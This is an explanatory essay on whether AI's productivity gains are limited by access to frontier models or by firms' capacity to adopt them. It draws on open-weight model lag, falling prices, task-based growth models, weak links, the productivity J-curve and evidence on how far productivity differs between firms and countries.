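# Whether AI's economic gains depend on access to frontier models or on firms' capacity to adopt them

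## The question and the background it needs

Two firms in the same industry can buy the same AI subscription and get very different results. Suppose both are insurance brokers with a hundred employees. The first keeps its client files in one searchable system, finds the few tasks where staff lose the most time, trains them on those tasks and changes who checks what. After a year it handles a tenth more policies with the same staff. The second sends everyone a login and a link to a help page. A few enthusiasts use the tool every day, most others use it to tidy up emails, and the number of policies per employee doesn't change.

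When AI raises output, part of the gain comes from what the best models can do and part from a firm's ability to use any model well. People disagree about which of the two limits the gains. The disagreement matters in practice because the US government has already ordered leading models off the market once, and some people who fear the dangers of AI want to slow its development altogether.

### Terms

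The simplest measure of productivity is output per hour of work. A firm can raise that figure just by buying more equipment, so economists also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. If a firm's output grows 4% in a year while its staff work the same hours and its stock of machines and software grows 6%, its output per hour rises 4%. If labour makes up two thirds of the firm's costs and capital one third, the extra capital accounts for 2 percentage points of that growth (a third of 6), and TFP growth accounts for the other 2.

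Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which economists call productivity dispersion. Leading firms are the most productive in their industry, and laggard firms are far less productive. Economists often call the leaders "frontier firms", a different use of the word from "frontier model", which means one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Frontier access means being able to use the newest and most capable models rather than older, cheaper or freely downloadable ones. Adoption capacity is a firm's ability to turn an available technology into output through its management, skills, data and organisation of work. In the example, both brokers had the same access, but only one had much adoption capacity.

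Diffusion is the spread of a technology, both across firms and within them. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, separates the extensive margin, meaning how many firms and workers use AI at all, from the intensive margin, meaning how deeply AI changes how they work. The extensive margin is easier to measure. About 17.5% of US businesses used AI in February 2026, according to Census Bureau data, but that measure would count both brokers as adopters.

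Many economists class AI with steam power, electricity and the computer as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Such technologies tend to raise productivity slowly because firms must first make complementary investments in training, data, software and reorganisation. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues from past cases that each dollar of tangible technology draws nine or ten dollars of such intangible investment, as Wells (2026) reported in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article for the Richmond Fed's magazine. Most of that spending does not show up as output, so measured productivity can dip or stall while it goes on and rise afterwards, which Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve. Flat productivity figures in the early years are therefore hard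 to interpret, because firms may still be investing or the technology may not do much for them.

A one-time rise in the level of output also differs from a lasting rise in its growth rate, though public debate about AI often conflates the two. Alexander Arnon of the Wharton School, whose forecast Wells describes, expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. This is a rise in level, because the boost to growth nearly disappears. It is about 0.15 of a percentage point a year in the first decade, half that over the next twenty years and about 0.04 after that. If the first decade's boost lasted fifty years, the gain by 2075 would be close to 8%. A lasting rise in growth needs a continuing source of productivity gains, and the usual candidate is AI that speeds up research.

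### Access in late 2026

Very few companies make frontier models. When Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and ranks AI models, relaunched its capability index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

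A small firm can rent either of the top two models on the same terms as a large one. Both models have a list price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output. Some limits on access remain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Government can also intervene, as it did in the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, which was part of what Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, called a "checkered history".

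A firm that cannot or does not want to rent a frontier model can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Gillin (2026) explains in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that the developers of these models do not necessarily release the training data or methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use. How far open-weight models trail the frontier is the most useful single number for judging the effect of losing frontier access.

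For general work, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by around four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap in score is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can. Mozilla concluded that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours.

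The lag varies by model and over time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. Releases since 2024 were mostly two to six months behind at launch. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A firm whose customers or lawyers rule out Chinese models therefore faces a gap of about six months instead of three.

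Four months may also understate how far open-weight models lag on hard tasks. In September Mozilla announced that open models had caught up on capability and price, with the best of them three points behind the closed leader on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis found a twelve-point gap on the October version, which takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, more easily than to private ones. But the new version also uses different, harder tests, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from keeping questions or answers private. The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and an analysis by the UK government's AI institute puts it at four to seven months, as Semafor's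 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August.

Developers have nonetheless moved to open-weight models in large numbers. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway routes developers' requests to various AI models, showing that the open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The figures cover one company's customers and count tokens, which people use more freely when they are cheap, so they are weak evidence of open-weight models' share of economic value.

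Access also depends on price, which has fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest for new capabilities, 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at the lowest of these rates, a capability that only a rich firm could use heavily this year will be within a small firm's budget in a year or two.

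Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr commented under their article that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price. Finished work also costs a firm more than the model's answer, because somebody has to supply the right documents, catch the mistakes and sign off the result. The benchmark figures give no reason to think that those costs fall 13-fold a year.

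### Three positions

Those who think capability is the limit start from what models still get wrong. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that in November 2026 it tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that top its capability index. If a person must check and redo everything, even a well-run firm saves little. Once a model is reliable enough, the same subscription delivers finished work. A sufficiently capable model might even do the adopting, by sorting the second broker's messy files and writing the software that connects them. A narrower version of this position applies only to certain fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) accept that many tasks cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, and look for the value of frontier models in areas such as chip design, biology and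 quantitative trading.

Those who think adoption is the limit reply that most firms have barely used the models they already have. Brookings calls this view "bottlenecked diffusion". It holds that the main barrier to lasting gains is whether firms have the organisation and complementary investments to use AI well, which access alone does not supply. On this view, a new frontier model adds little for a firm that has not reorganised around the old one. Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models reach almost the same accuracy on his company's benchmark of enterprise tasks. DevRev benefits if customers believe this, but the claim can be tested. If it holds up widely, the newest model matters little for ordinary office work.

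The remaining position is that the two multiply each other. Suppose a firm's gain equals the capability of its model times its adoption capacity. With invented numbers, a model with capability 10 yields 8 for a leading firm with an adoption capacity of 0.8, and 2 for a laggard with 0.2. Raising capability to 12 adds 1.6 for the leading firm and 0.4 for the laggard, so the improvement is worth four times as much to the firm that was already ahead. Better management is likewise worth more when the model is better. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask which single factor limits the whole economy, but one can still ask which is scarcer in a particular firm and which would be cheaper to improve.

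### Why the answer matters for policy

A restriction limits who may use a frontier model, while a slowdown delays the building of more capable ones. Critics say that both reduce economic growth. If model capability limits the gains from AI, the critics have a strong case, because a firm without the newest model loses whatever that model would have added, and a slowdown imposes this loss on every firm at once. If firms' capacity to adopt AI limits the gains, most firms can keep gaining from existing models for a long time, so the loss is small, and a government that wants growth would do better to focus on skills and management. If capability and adoption amplify each other's effects, leading firms bear most of the loss, and an average across all firms would understate what those firms lose.

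The size of the loss also depends on whether AI raises the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose all of Arnon's 1.5% gain required frontier access and a restriction delayed it by four months, the typical lag of open-weight models. The economy would have a one-time loss of a third of 1.5%, or 0.5% of one year's output. If frontier models instead permanently added half a percentage point to annual growth, a four-month delay would leave output about 0.17% lower in every later year.

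Neither calculation would apply if frontier progress slowed. Epoch AI, Mozilla and Raschka all measured the lag while the frontier was advancing and the makers of open-weight models could learn from it, for instance by training their models on a stronger model's answers. If the frontier stopped advancing, open-weight models would probably catch up, and firms would all be limited to the same level of capability instead of facing a four-month delay.

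## What economic theory says about access and adoption

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu offers a simple way to quantify both access and adoption. He treats the economy as a set of tasks and asks what happens when AI makes some of them cheaper. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting, which states that total output rises by roughly the affected tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the average saving on those tasks.

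The share of affected tasks depends on both the model and the firm, so it helps to split it in two:

gain = E × a × s

E is the share of all costs that goes on tasks AI can do. The fraction of those tasks on which firms use AI well is a, and s is the proportion of the cost they save when they do. Take an economy that spends $100, with $20 of it on tasks AI can do. If firms use AI well on a quarter of those tasks, it affects $5 of spending. A 30% saving on $5 is $1.50, which firms can spend on producing something else, so output rises by about 1.5%. These values are invented, but they show how the gain responds when one factor changes at a time:

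| Case | E | a | s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Better model | 25% | 25% | 33% | 2.1% |
| Adoption doubles | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Both | 25% | 50% | 33% | 4.1% |

Adoption looks more important in this example only because it doubles, while the other two factors rise by 25% and 10%. A 10% rise in any of the three would raise the gain by 10%, so their relative importance depends on how much further each can rise and at what cost. With the old model, full adoption would give a gain of 6%. The better model adds about 0.6 percentage points when adoption is 25% and 1.1 when it is 50%, because its effect is multiplied by adoption.

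Acemoglu's own estimate is lower. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), he expects AI to affect about 5% of output and to raise productivity by 0.71% over ten years. Those figures imply an average saving of about 14%. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. The formula's estimates are therefore only as reliable as its inputs, which economists dispute.

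Economists disagree about which tasks AI will learn to do. Acemoglu thinks it will learn tasks with a clear measure of success, such as transcribing audio, and will do little for work like diagnosing a patient or teaching a class. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia thinks tasks lie on a continuous scale of difficulty and that models will keep moving up it. AI Frontiers suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds steady, Acemoglu is right. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is reaching the harder tasks too.

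### When a better model changes adoption

The formula's biggest omission is that a depends on the model. Suppose a task costs a firm $100 of staff time. An AI draft costs $5 and checking it costs $40. When the draft is wrong, someone redoes the task for the full $100. If 60% of drafts are wrong, the average cost is $105, and a well-run firm doesn't use the tool. If a new model gets only 30% wrong, the average cost falls to $75 and the same firm uses it every time. For that task, a has gone from zero to one without any change in the firm's management.

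This effect could be large. If the better model in the table also raised a from 25% to 36%, the gain would be 3%, the same as from doubling adoption of the old model. Forecasters disagree about how readily firms will respond. Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over a decade, assumes that firms will fund any profitable use. Unlike electricity and steam, AI might make its own adoption easier by automating compliance work. The OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, expects barely 0.5 points because regulation, licensing and liability rules slow adoption whatever the model can do. Evidence that AI use was levelling off in heavily regulated industries but still spreading elsewhere would support the OECD's view.

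A survey that finds low use of AI doesn't show that firms lack the capacity to adopt it. One way to tell is to compare leading and laggard firms in the same industry. If the leaders already make money by using last year's model on tasks the laggards still do by hand, the model was good enough and limited capacity to adopt it held the laggards back.

The size of the gain when a firm first adopts AI also helps show whether access or adoption was holding it back. In Jones and Tonetti's theory, firms hand a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch then adds nothing to productivity, and the gains come later, as the machine improves. A firm that switches late gets the accumulated gains all at once. A large, immediate gain from a model that has been on sale for a year therefore suggests that firms were slow to adopt it, while a large gain from a model released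 last week could mean only that it is much better than the previous one.

The formula also leaves out research. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels. It argues that more computer-intensive research alone could double productivity growth. If so, E × a × s measures only the gain from doing today's work more cheaply.

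### Weak links

Hulten's theorem treats a dollar saved on one task as a dollar that firms can use anywhere, but moving resources between tasks inside a firm takes some effort. Suppose ten people at an insurance broker handle 100 policies a week. Four collect documents from clients, four draft quotes, and two check the quotes and sign them off, and all ten are fully busy. An AI tool halves drafting time. If nobody changes jobs, the broker still handles 100 policies, because it can't collect documents or check quotes any faster, and the drafters are idle half the time. If the broker moves the spare staff to the other steps, 100 policies take only eight people's work, so ten people can handle 125.

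Now suppose a frontier model does all the drafting. The broker could handle 167 policies a week if it redeployed its staff. Otherwise it would still handle 100, and the better model would have added nothing.

Charles Jones of Stanford calls the steps that hold back the rest "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

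How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as at the broker. Below one, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one cannot replace another. Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share x of GDP:

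new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − x)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ)

In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 1%. Half of all labour income, the model's stand-in for work that can be done remotely on a computer, is about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by just under a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5, automating that third would raise GDP by 50%, and at 0.75 GDP would more than triple.

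This calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so in the broker example nobody changes jobs. If all the freed resources moved into the remaining tasks and worked equally well there, the gain from automating a third of GDP would be nearly 80% instead of 20%. The real gain would lie between the two, depending on how quickly people can retrain and how well firms reorganise. Much of the gap therefore depends on adoption.

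The evidence for a low σ is decent but indirect. Estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on σ, mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They also report that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously over the period. A σ below one would produce this pattern, because firms can't replace all their other inputs with cheap computing. The same test would work for AI. If AI's share of income kept rising as its price fell, firms would be substituting it for other inputs on a large scale, which would undermine the weak-links argument.

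Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual pace, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Using machines for more tasks therefore contributed much more than improving machines for the same tasks. The estimate is shaky because they measured how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. It also can't separate E from a, because firms in their theory adopt as soon as it is profitable.

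The weak-links argument can support either side. On the blog Conversable Economist (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article suggests that organisational and political change could be the limiting step. But if the slowest step is one that today's models can't do and the next one can, the new model is worth far more than its average improvement would suggest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The argument is easier to check inside a firm. If staff finish AI-assisted tasks much faster but total output barely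 moves and work piles up before the steps without AI, the firm has a weak link.

### The productivity J-curve

Fixing weak links takes complementary investments, and the productivity J-curve arises because the statistics leave these investments out. Suppose the broker takes five of its 100 staff off policies for a year to reorganise its client files and train colleagues. It handles 5% fewer policies with the same number of paid hours, so its measured productivity falls by about 5%. The five have produced something valuable, but the statistics don't count well-organised files as output. Later the broker handles more policies with the same staff. Its measured productivity then rises quickly, but part of that rise is the return on the uncounted investment.

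*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives a formula for the error that uncounted investment causes in measured TFP growth. For each type of investment, the error is the product of three numbers: the uncounted investment that goes with each counted dollar, the counted investment as a share of output, and the gap between the growth rates of investment and the existing capital stock. Suppose each dollar of software brings nine dollars of uncounted reorganisation, software investment is 2% of output, and that investment grows 10% a year while the software stock grows 5%. The official figures understate TFP growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. When investment growth slows to the same rate as the stock's, the error disappears, even though firms are still reorganising. If it slows further, the official figures overstate TFP growth.

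Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the uncounted investment from stock prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, they may be pricing in its trained staff and reorganised processes. An earlier study found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, and the J-curve paper assumes $10 per dollar of software and hardware. A high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or optimism, so the $10 figure may be too high. After adjusting for computer hardware and software, the paper's published version (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) estimates that TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

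The size of the error varies a lot between technologies. Research and development also draws uncounted investment, but companies have spent on it steadily for decades, so the understatement and the overstatement nearly cancel. Software was still in the early part of its curve in 2017, and AI had barely begun. To explain the slowdown in US GDP growth, each dollar that companies spent on AI in 2017 would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought that plausible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years.

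The theory can be used to explain away any disappointing productivity figure, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not use it that way. Many economists had wondered whether uncounted investment explained the slump in US productivity growth after 2004. In the 2018 draft, TFP growth adjusted for that investment fell from 2.53% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.85% in 2005–2017, a bigger drop than in the official figures.

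Data on individual firms allow a stricter test, and researchers have already looked for the curve in US manufacturing. Productivity should dip first and rise later in firms that invest heavily in AI, and the dip should be deeper in those that reorganise more. If firms that adopted early and retrained their staff still show no rise after several years, the technology probably did little for them. It would also count against the theory if investing in AI raised a company's market value by no more than the amount spent, because that would mean the technology needs few complementary investments.

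### Waiting for the next version

A firm that reorganises around one model also has to consider how much of that work will still be useful when the next model arrives. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976, in an essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that economists had neglected how firms' expectations of future innovation affect whether they adopt what is available now. A buyer who expects a much better machine next year may sensibly keep the old one, even if that looks backward.

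Suppose a firm must spend $100,000 to set up the current model, which would then save it $60,000 a year. It expects a better model in a year. If it would have to redo all the set-up work for the new model, adopting now costs an extra $100,000 and saves $60,000 in the meantime, so it should wait. If 70% of the work carries over, the extra cost is $30,000, so it should adopt now. If the better model is two years away, adopting now pays even when nothing carries over, because the firm saves $120,000 before that model arrives. Slower progress can therefore bring adoption forward.

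In the E × a × s model, expectations of this kind would lower adoption (a). The better model in the table raises the gain from 1.5% to 2.1% if adoption stays at 25%. If enough firms wait for the version after it that adoption falls to 18%, the gain drops back to about 1.5%.

For AI, the strength of the effect depends mostly on set-up costs. Firms rent models by the token, and swapping one for another can be as simple as changing a setting. Cleaned-up data and trained staff remain useful after a switch, but instructions and checks written around one model's mistakes do not, and neither does software built to do something the next model does by itself. The rapid fall in prices that Roodman and Bye measured gives firms a reason to delay projects that use a lot of tokens, but little reason to delay staff training.

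Some evidence from before the AI era supports Rosenberg's argument. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled firms that expect the best current technology to improve, and found support for the argument when testing the model on data. For AI the effect is hard to isolate, because the improvements that tempt firms to wait also give them better models to use now. An announcement that a new model is coming, or that one is delayed, would separate the two, because it changes what firms expect without changing what they can already use. If firms put off projects when a model is announced and start them when it is delayed, they are behaving as Rosenberg predicted. If they instead cancel projects after a delay, they had been investing in the hope of better models, and slower progress would reduce adoption.

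## Productivity gaps between firms and whether laggards catch up

If adoption capacity limits what firms gain from technology, the effect should have been visible long before AI. Competitors can usually buy the same machines and software, so firms that use them badly should fall well behind and take a long time to catch up. Economists have measured how wide these gaps are and how quickly they close, but have found it much harder to work out what causes them.

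### How wide the gaps are

Economists measure productivity dispersion by comparing a plant near the top of its industry with one near the bottom. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a review of this research, reports that in narrow US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile produces on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile with the same measured labour, capital and materials. In China and India the average ratio is above five.

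Productivity gaps between plants persist, though any one plant's lead tends to shrink. According to estimates Syverson cites, a plant that is 20% more productive than its industry's average this year will typically be 12% to 16% above it next year. More productive plants are also more likely to survive in almost every country and industry that economists have studied.

The newest official US figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), compare the plant at the 75th percentile with the one at the 25th in each of 86 manufacturing industries. Averaged across industries, the ratios are:

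| Measure | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Output per hour, larger plants counting for more | 2.13 | 2.55 |
| TFP | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| TFP, larger plants counting for more | 1.58 | 1.63 |

Output per hour varies more than TFP partly because plants differ in how much machinery they have and how many half-finished parts they buy. The logarithm of productivity within an industry roughly follows a bell curve, so a TFP ratio of 1.70 between the 75th and 25th percentiles implies a ratio of about 2.7 between the 90th and 10th. That is well above Syverson's 1.92, from a 2004 study, but differences in method may account for some of the increase.

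The TFP gap was the same in 1999 as in 1987, grew to 1.78 by 2008 and has narrowed a little since. The Census Bureau warns against reading much into short-run movements, because plants rotate in and out of the sample. According to its *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)*, the series now also covers retail, at five-year intervals up to 2017. These figures all end before firms began using generative AI.

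### Leading firms and the rest

*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) compares firms using company accounts from 24 OECD countries for 1997 to 2014, excluding farming, finance and firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer. It defines leading firms as the top 5% by productivity in each industry each year, regardless of country. A typical industry has about 80 leading firms, and they are three to four times as productive as the others.

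Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew 2.8% a year at leading manufacturers and 0.6% at the rest. In services, it grew 3.6% and 0.4% a year, or about 54% and 5% over the twelve years. Extra machinery explains little of the difference, since the gap in total factor productivity, which accounts for capital, widened about as fast.

Productivity growth slowed in many rich countries during this period, but the best firms were still improving quickly. The slowdown therefore looks more like a failure of diffusion than the drying up of innovation that some economists inferred. Andrews and colleagues also found that industries where the gap widened faster had slower growth overall, by about 0.6 percentage points a year at the average pace of widening. If the leaders had pulled ahead while other firms kept improving as before, those industries should have grown faster. Part of this link is arithmetic,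 though, because when most firms in an industry stagnate for any reason, the gap widens and the industry's average growth falls.

### Other reasons the gap could widen

The gap may partly reflect market power. Company accounts record revenue, so a firm that raises its prices because it has few competitors looks more productive. Andrews and colleagues estimated each firm's markup, the margin of price over cost, and removed it from measured TFP. The corrected gap widened by a similar amount. Rising markups explained about a third of the widening in services before the financial crisis, but most of that effect disappeared afterwards. The correction is imperfect because they had no data on the prices firms charged. Syverson also notes that efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue-based measures understate their productivity.

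Unmeasured investment is a more serious problem. The accounts include some spending on software and research, but leave out most of what firms spend on training, brands and better ways of organising work. As with the productivity J-curve, the return shows up as higher TFP. If leading firms spend more on these things, the gap would remain, but it would come from complementary investments that the laggards didn't make. The accounts can't show whether the laggards were unable to make them or had good reason to think they would be unprofitable.

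Andrews and colleagues pick the top 5% of firms afresh each year, so the gap could widen merely because firms' results became more erratic, even if no firm had pulled ahead for good. They tested this by averaging each firm's productivity over three years, and the gap still widened. Leading firms also became harder to displace. In services, 48% of leaders in 2001–2003 had been leaders a year earlier, compared with 55% in 2011–2013. Over the same period, the share of leaders that had been in the top fifth of their industry a year earlier rose from 69% to 77%.

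### How fast laggards catch up

Laggard firms should grow faster than leading ones because they can copy what already works. Andrews and colleagues estimated that the extra growth associated with being a given distance behind the leaders fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Most of the decline came before the financial crisis.

Their data leave out many of the weakest firms because they are too small. *Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) uses official records covering nearly all firms in 13 countries between 1995 and 2014. It defines laggards as the least productive 40% of firms in an industry and compares them with the top 10% in the same country. Firms in the bottom tenth have about six employees on average, and those in the next three tenths have about twelve. Laggards employ almost 30% of workers but produce less than 12% of output.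 On those figures, raising their output per worker to the average of all other firms would increase total output by about a quarter. That is an upper limit, since they would also need more capital.

Laggards catch up, but more slowly in digital-intensive industries. For every extra 10% by which a group of laggards trailed the top firms, its output per worker grew about 2 percentage points faster the following year. This effect was 1.6 points in digital-intensive industries and 2.2 elsewhere. The difference was larger for total factor productivity, with 0.9 points in digital-intensive industries and 1.7 elsewhere. Berlingieri and colleagues tried eight measures of how much an industry relies on digital technology or skilled workers, and catch-up was slower in the more intensive industries on all eight.

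The raw estimates probably overstate how fast laggards catch up, because some have just had a bad year and are about to recover. In the same data, the typical firm at the top saw its productivity fall by about 16% the next year, as one would expect if many had just had an unusually good year. The estimates also include only firms that survived, so laggards that closed don't lower the average. Neither problem obviously explains why catch-up is slower in digital industries.

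The results on rented computing are especially relevant to AI because a small firm can pay for cloud services as it uses them, much as it now pays for a model by the token. Catch-up was also somewhat slower in industries that bought more computing services, even though paying by use should help laggards most. This was the weakest of the eight results for output per worker, and once Berlingieri and colleagues allowed for other aspects of digitalisation, buying more of these services no longer seemed to slow catch-up and may even have sped it up. They suggest that a firm needs equipment and skilled staff of its own before rented computing helps it much.

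The slowdown in catch-up linked to digitalization was worse in countries where more workers were over- or underqualified for their jobs, and where small firms paid higher interest than large ones. It was milder where governments spent more on business research. These are correlations across only 13 countries, but they fit the view that a lack of skills and money holds laggards back.

For much of this period, laggards in digital industries may have been slow to catch up because they lacked access to the leaders' technology as well as the capacity to use it. Leading digital firms often write their own software and don't share it. Google, for example, is one of the leading firms in the data of Andrews and colleagues, and no competitor could buy its search engine. Frontier models are different because small firms can rent them too.

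### When a wide gap comes before growth

A widening productivity gap between firms can also be a good sign. When a new technology appears, many firms try different ways of using it, and some succeed while others fail. Later the successful firms expand and the failures shrink or close, which raises average productivity and narrows the gap.

Foster, Grim and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation, Productivity Dispersion, and Productivity Growth*, tested this on US private firms from 1996 to 2013. They had no direct measure of innovation, so they used a surge of start-ups in an industry as a sign of it. They then followed the industry over the next two three-year periods, comparing it with industries that had no such surge. A rise of one percentage point in the start-up rate had these effects:

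| | Next three years | Three years after that |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between firms, high-tech industries | 0.9% wider | no clear change |
| Gap between firms, other industries | 0.6% wider | no clear change |
| Annual productivity growth, high-tech industries | no clear change | 1.1 points higher |
| Annual productivity growth, other industries | 0.8 points lower | 0.9 points higher |

Productivity dips and then rises, much as in the J-curve, but here the dip comes from failed experiments as well as uncounted investment. The pattern also holds outside high-tech industries.

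Experimentation by firms may explain why the productivity gap between them widened in the 1990s, but not why it widened faster after 2000. By then start-ups had become rarer in high-tech industries and productivity growth had fallen, so the gap should have narrowed. Foster and colleagues point to research showing that productive firms had become less likely to expand and unproductive ones less likely to shrink or close. This suggests that something was stopping the more productive firms from displacing the rest.

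If leading firms pull away over the next few years, that alone won't show whether the diffusion of AI has failed or has only just begun. The number of start-ups would be a useful clue. A widening gap would resemble the 1990s if there were also many new firms, including some built around AI, and the 2000s if there were few. In the first case, growth should follow within about six years.

### Countries that had the technology and countries that used it

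The cross-country record covers a much longer period. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied how technologies spread over two centuries, separating how long a technology took to reach a country after its invention from how intensively the country used it once it arrived.

New technologies used to take a long time to arrive, especially outside the West. Comin (2016) contrasts spindles and steamships with mobile phones and the internet, which reached rich and poor countries within a few years. Comin and Mestieri found that late arrival accounts for a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, arrival times converged, but intensity of use diverged and drove incomes apart. In an earlier draft, they calculated that changes in arrival and use together explain 80%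 of the divergence in income since 1820.

The 80% figure depends on the growth model used, because technology use affects income and income also affects technology use. People in poor countries, for example, buy fewer computers partly because they are poor. Even so, incomes kept diverging as access became nearly universal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that access is always the main constraint.

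The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar case about the richest countries in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country gets ahead by adopting new technologies across its economy, rather than by dominating the newest industries, as is commonly believed. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through one American industry after another, and the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put them to work. In the 1980s many people expected Japan, which led in consumer electronics and memory chips, to overtake the United States. Ding argues that Japan fell short because American businesses outside the computer industry adopted computers more widely,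 helped by universities that trained far more software engineers.

Ding's third case, Britain in the first industrial revolution, fits either view because Britain invented much of the new machinery and also used it most widely. The same is partly true of the United States and computers, since American companies designed many of the leading machines and much of the software. Germany and the United States are the cleanest comparison, but even there, American factories could buy German dyes. The case suggests that a country can grow rich without leading in the most advanced industry, provided it can buy what that industry makes, but it is much weaker evidence about countries that cannot.

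### Why laggards lag

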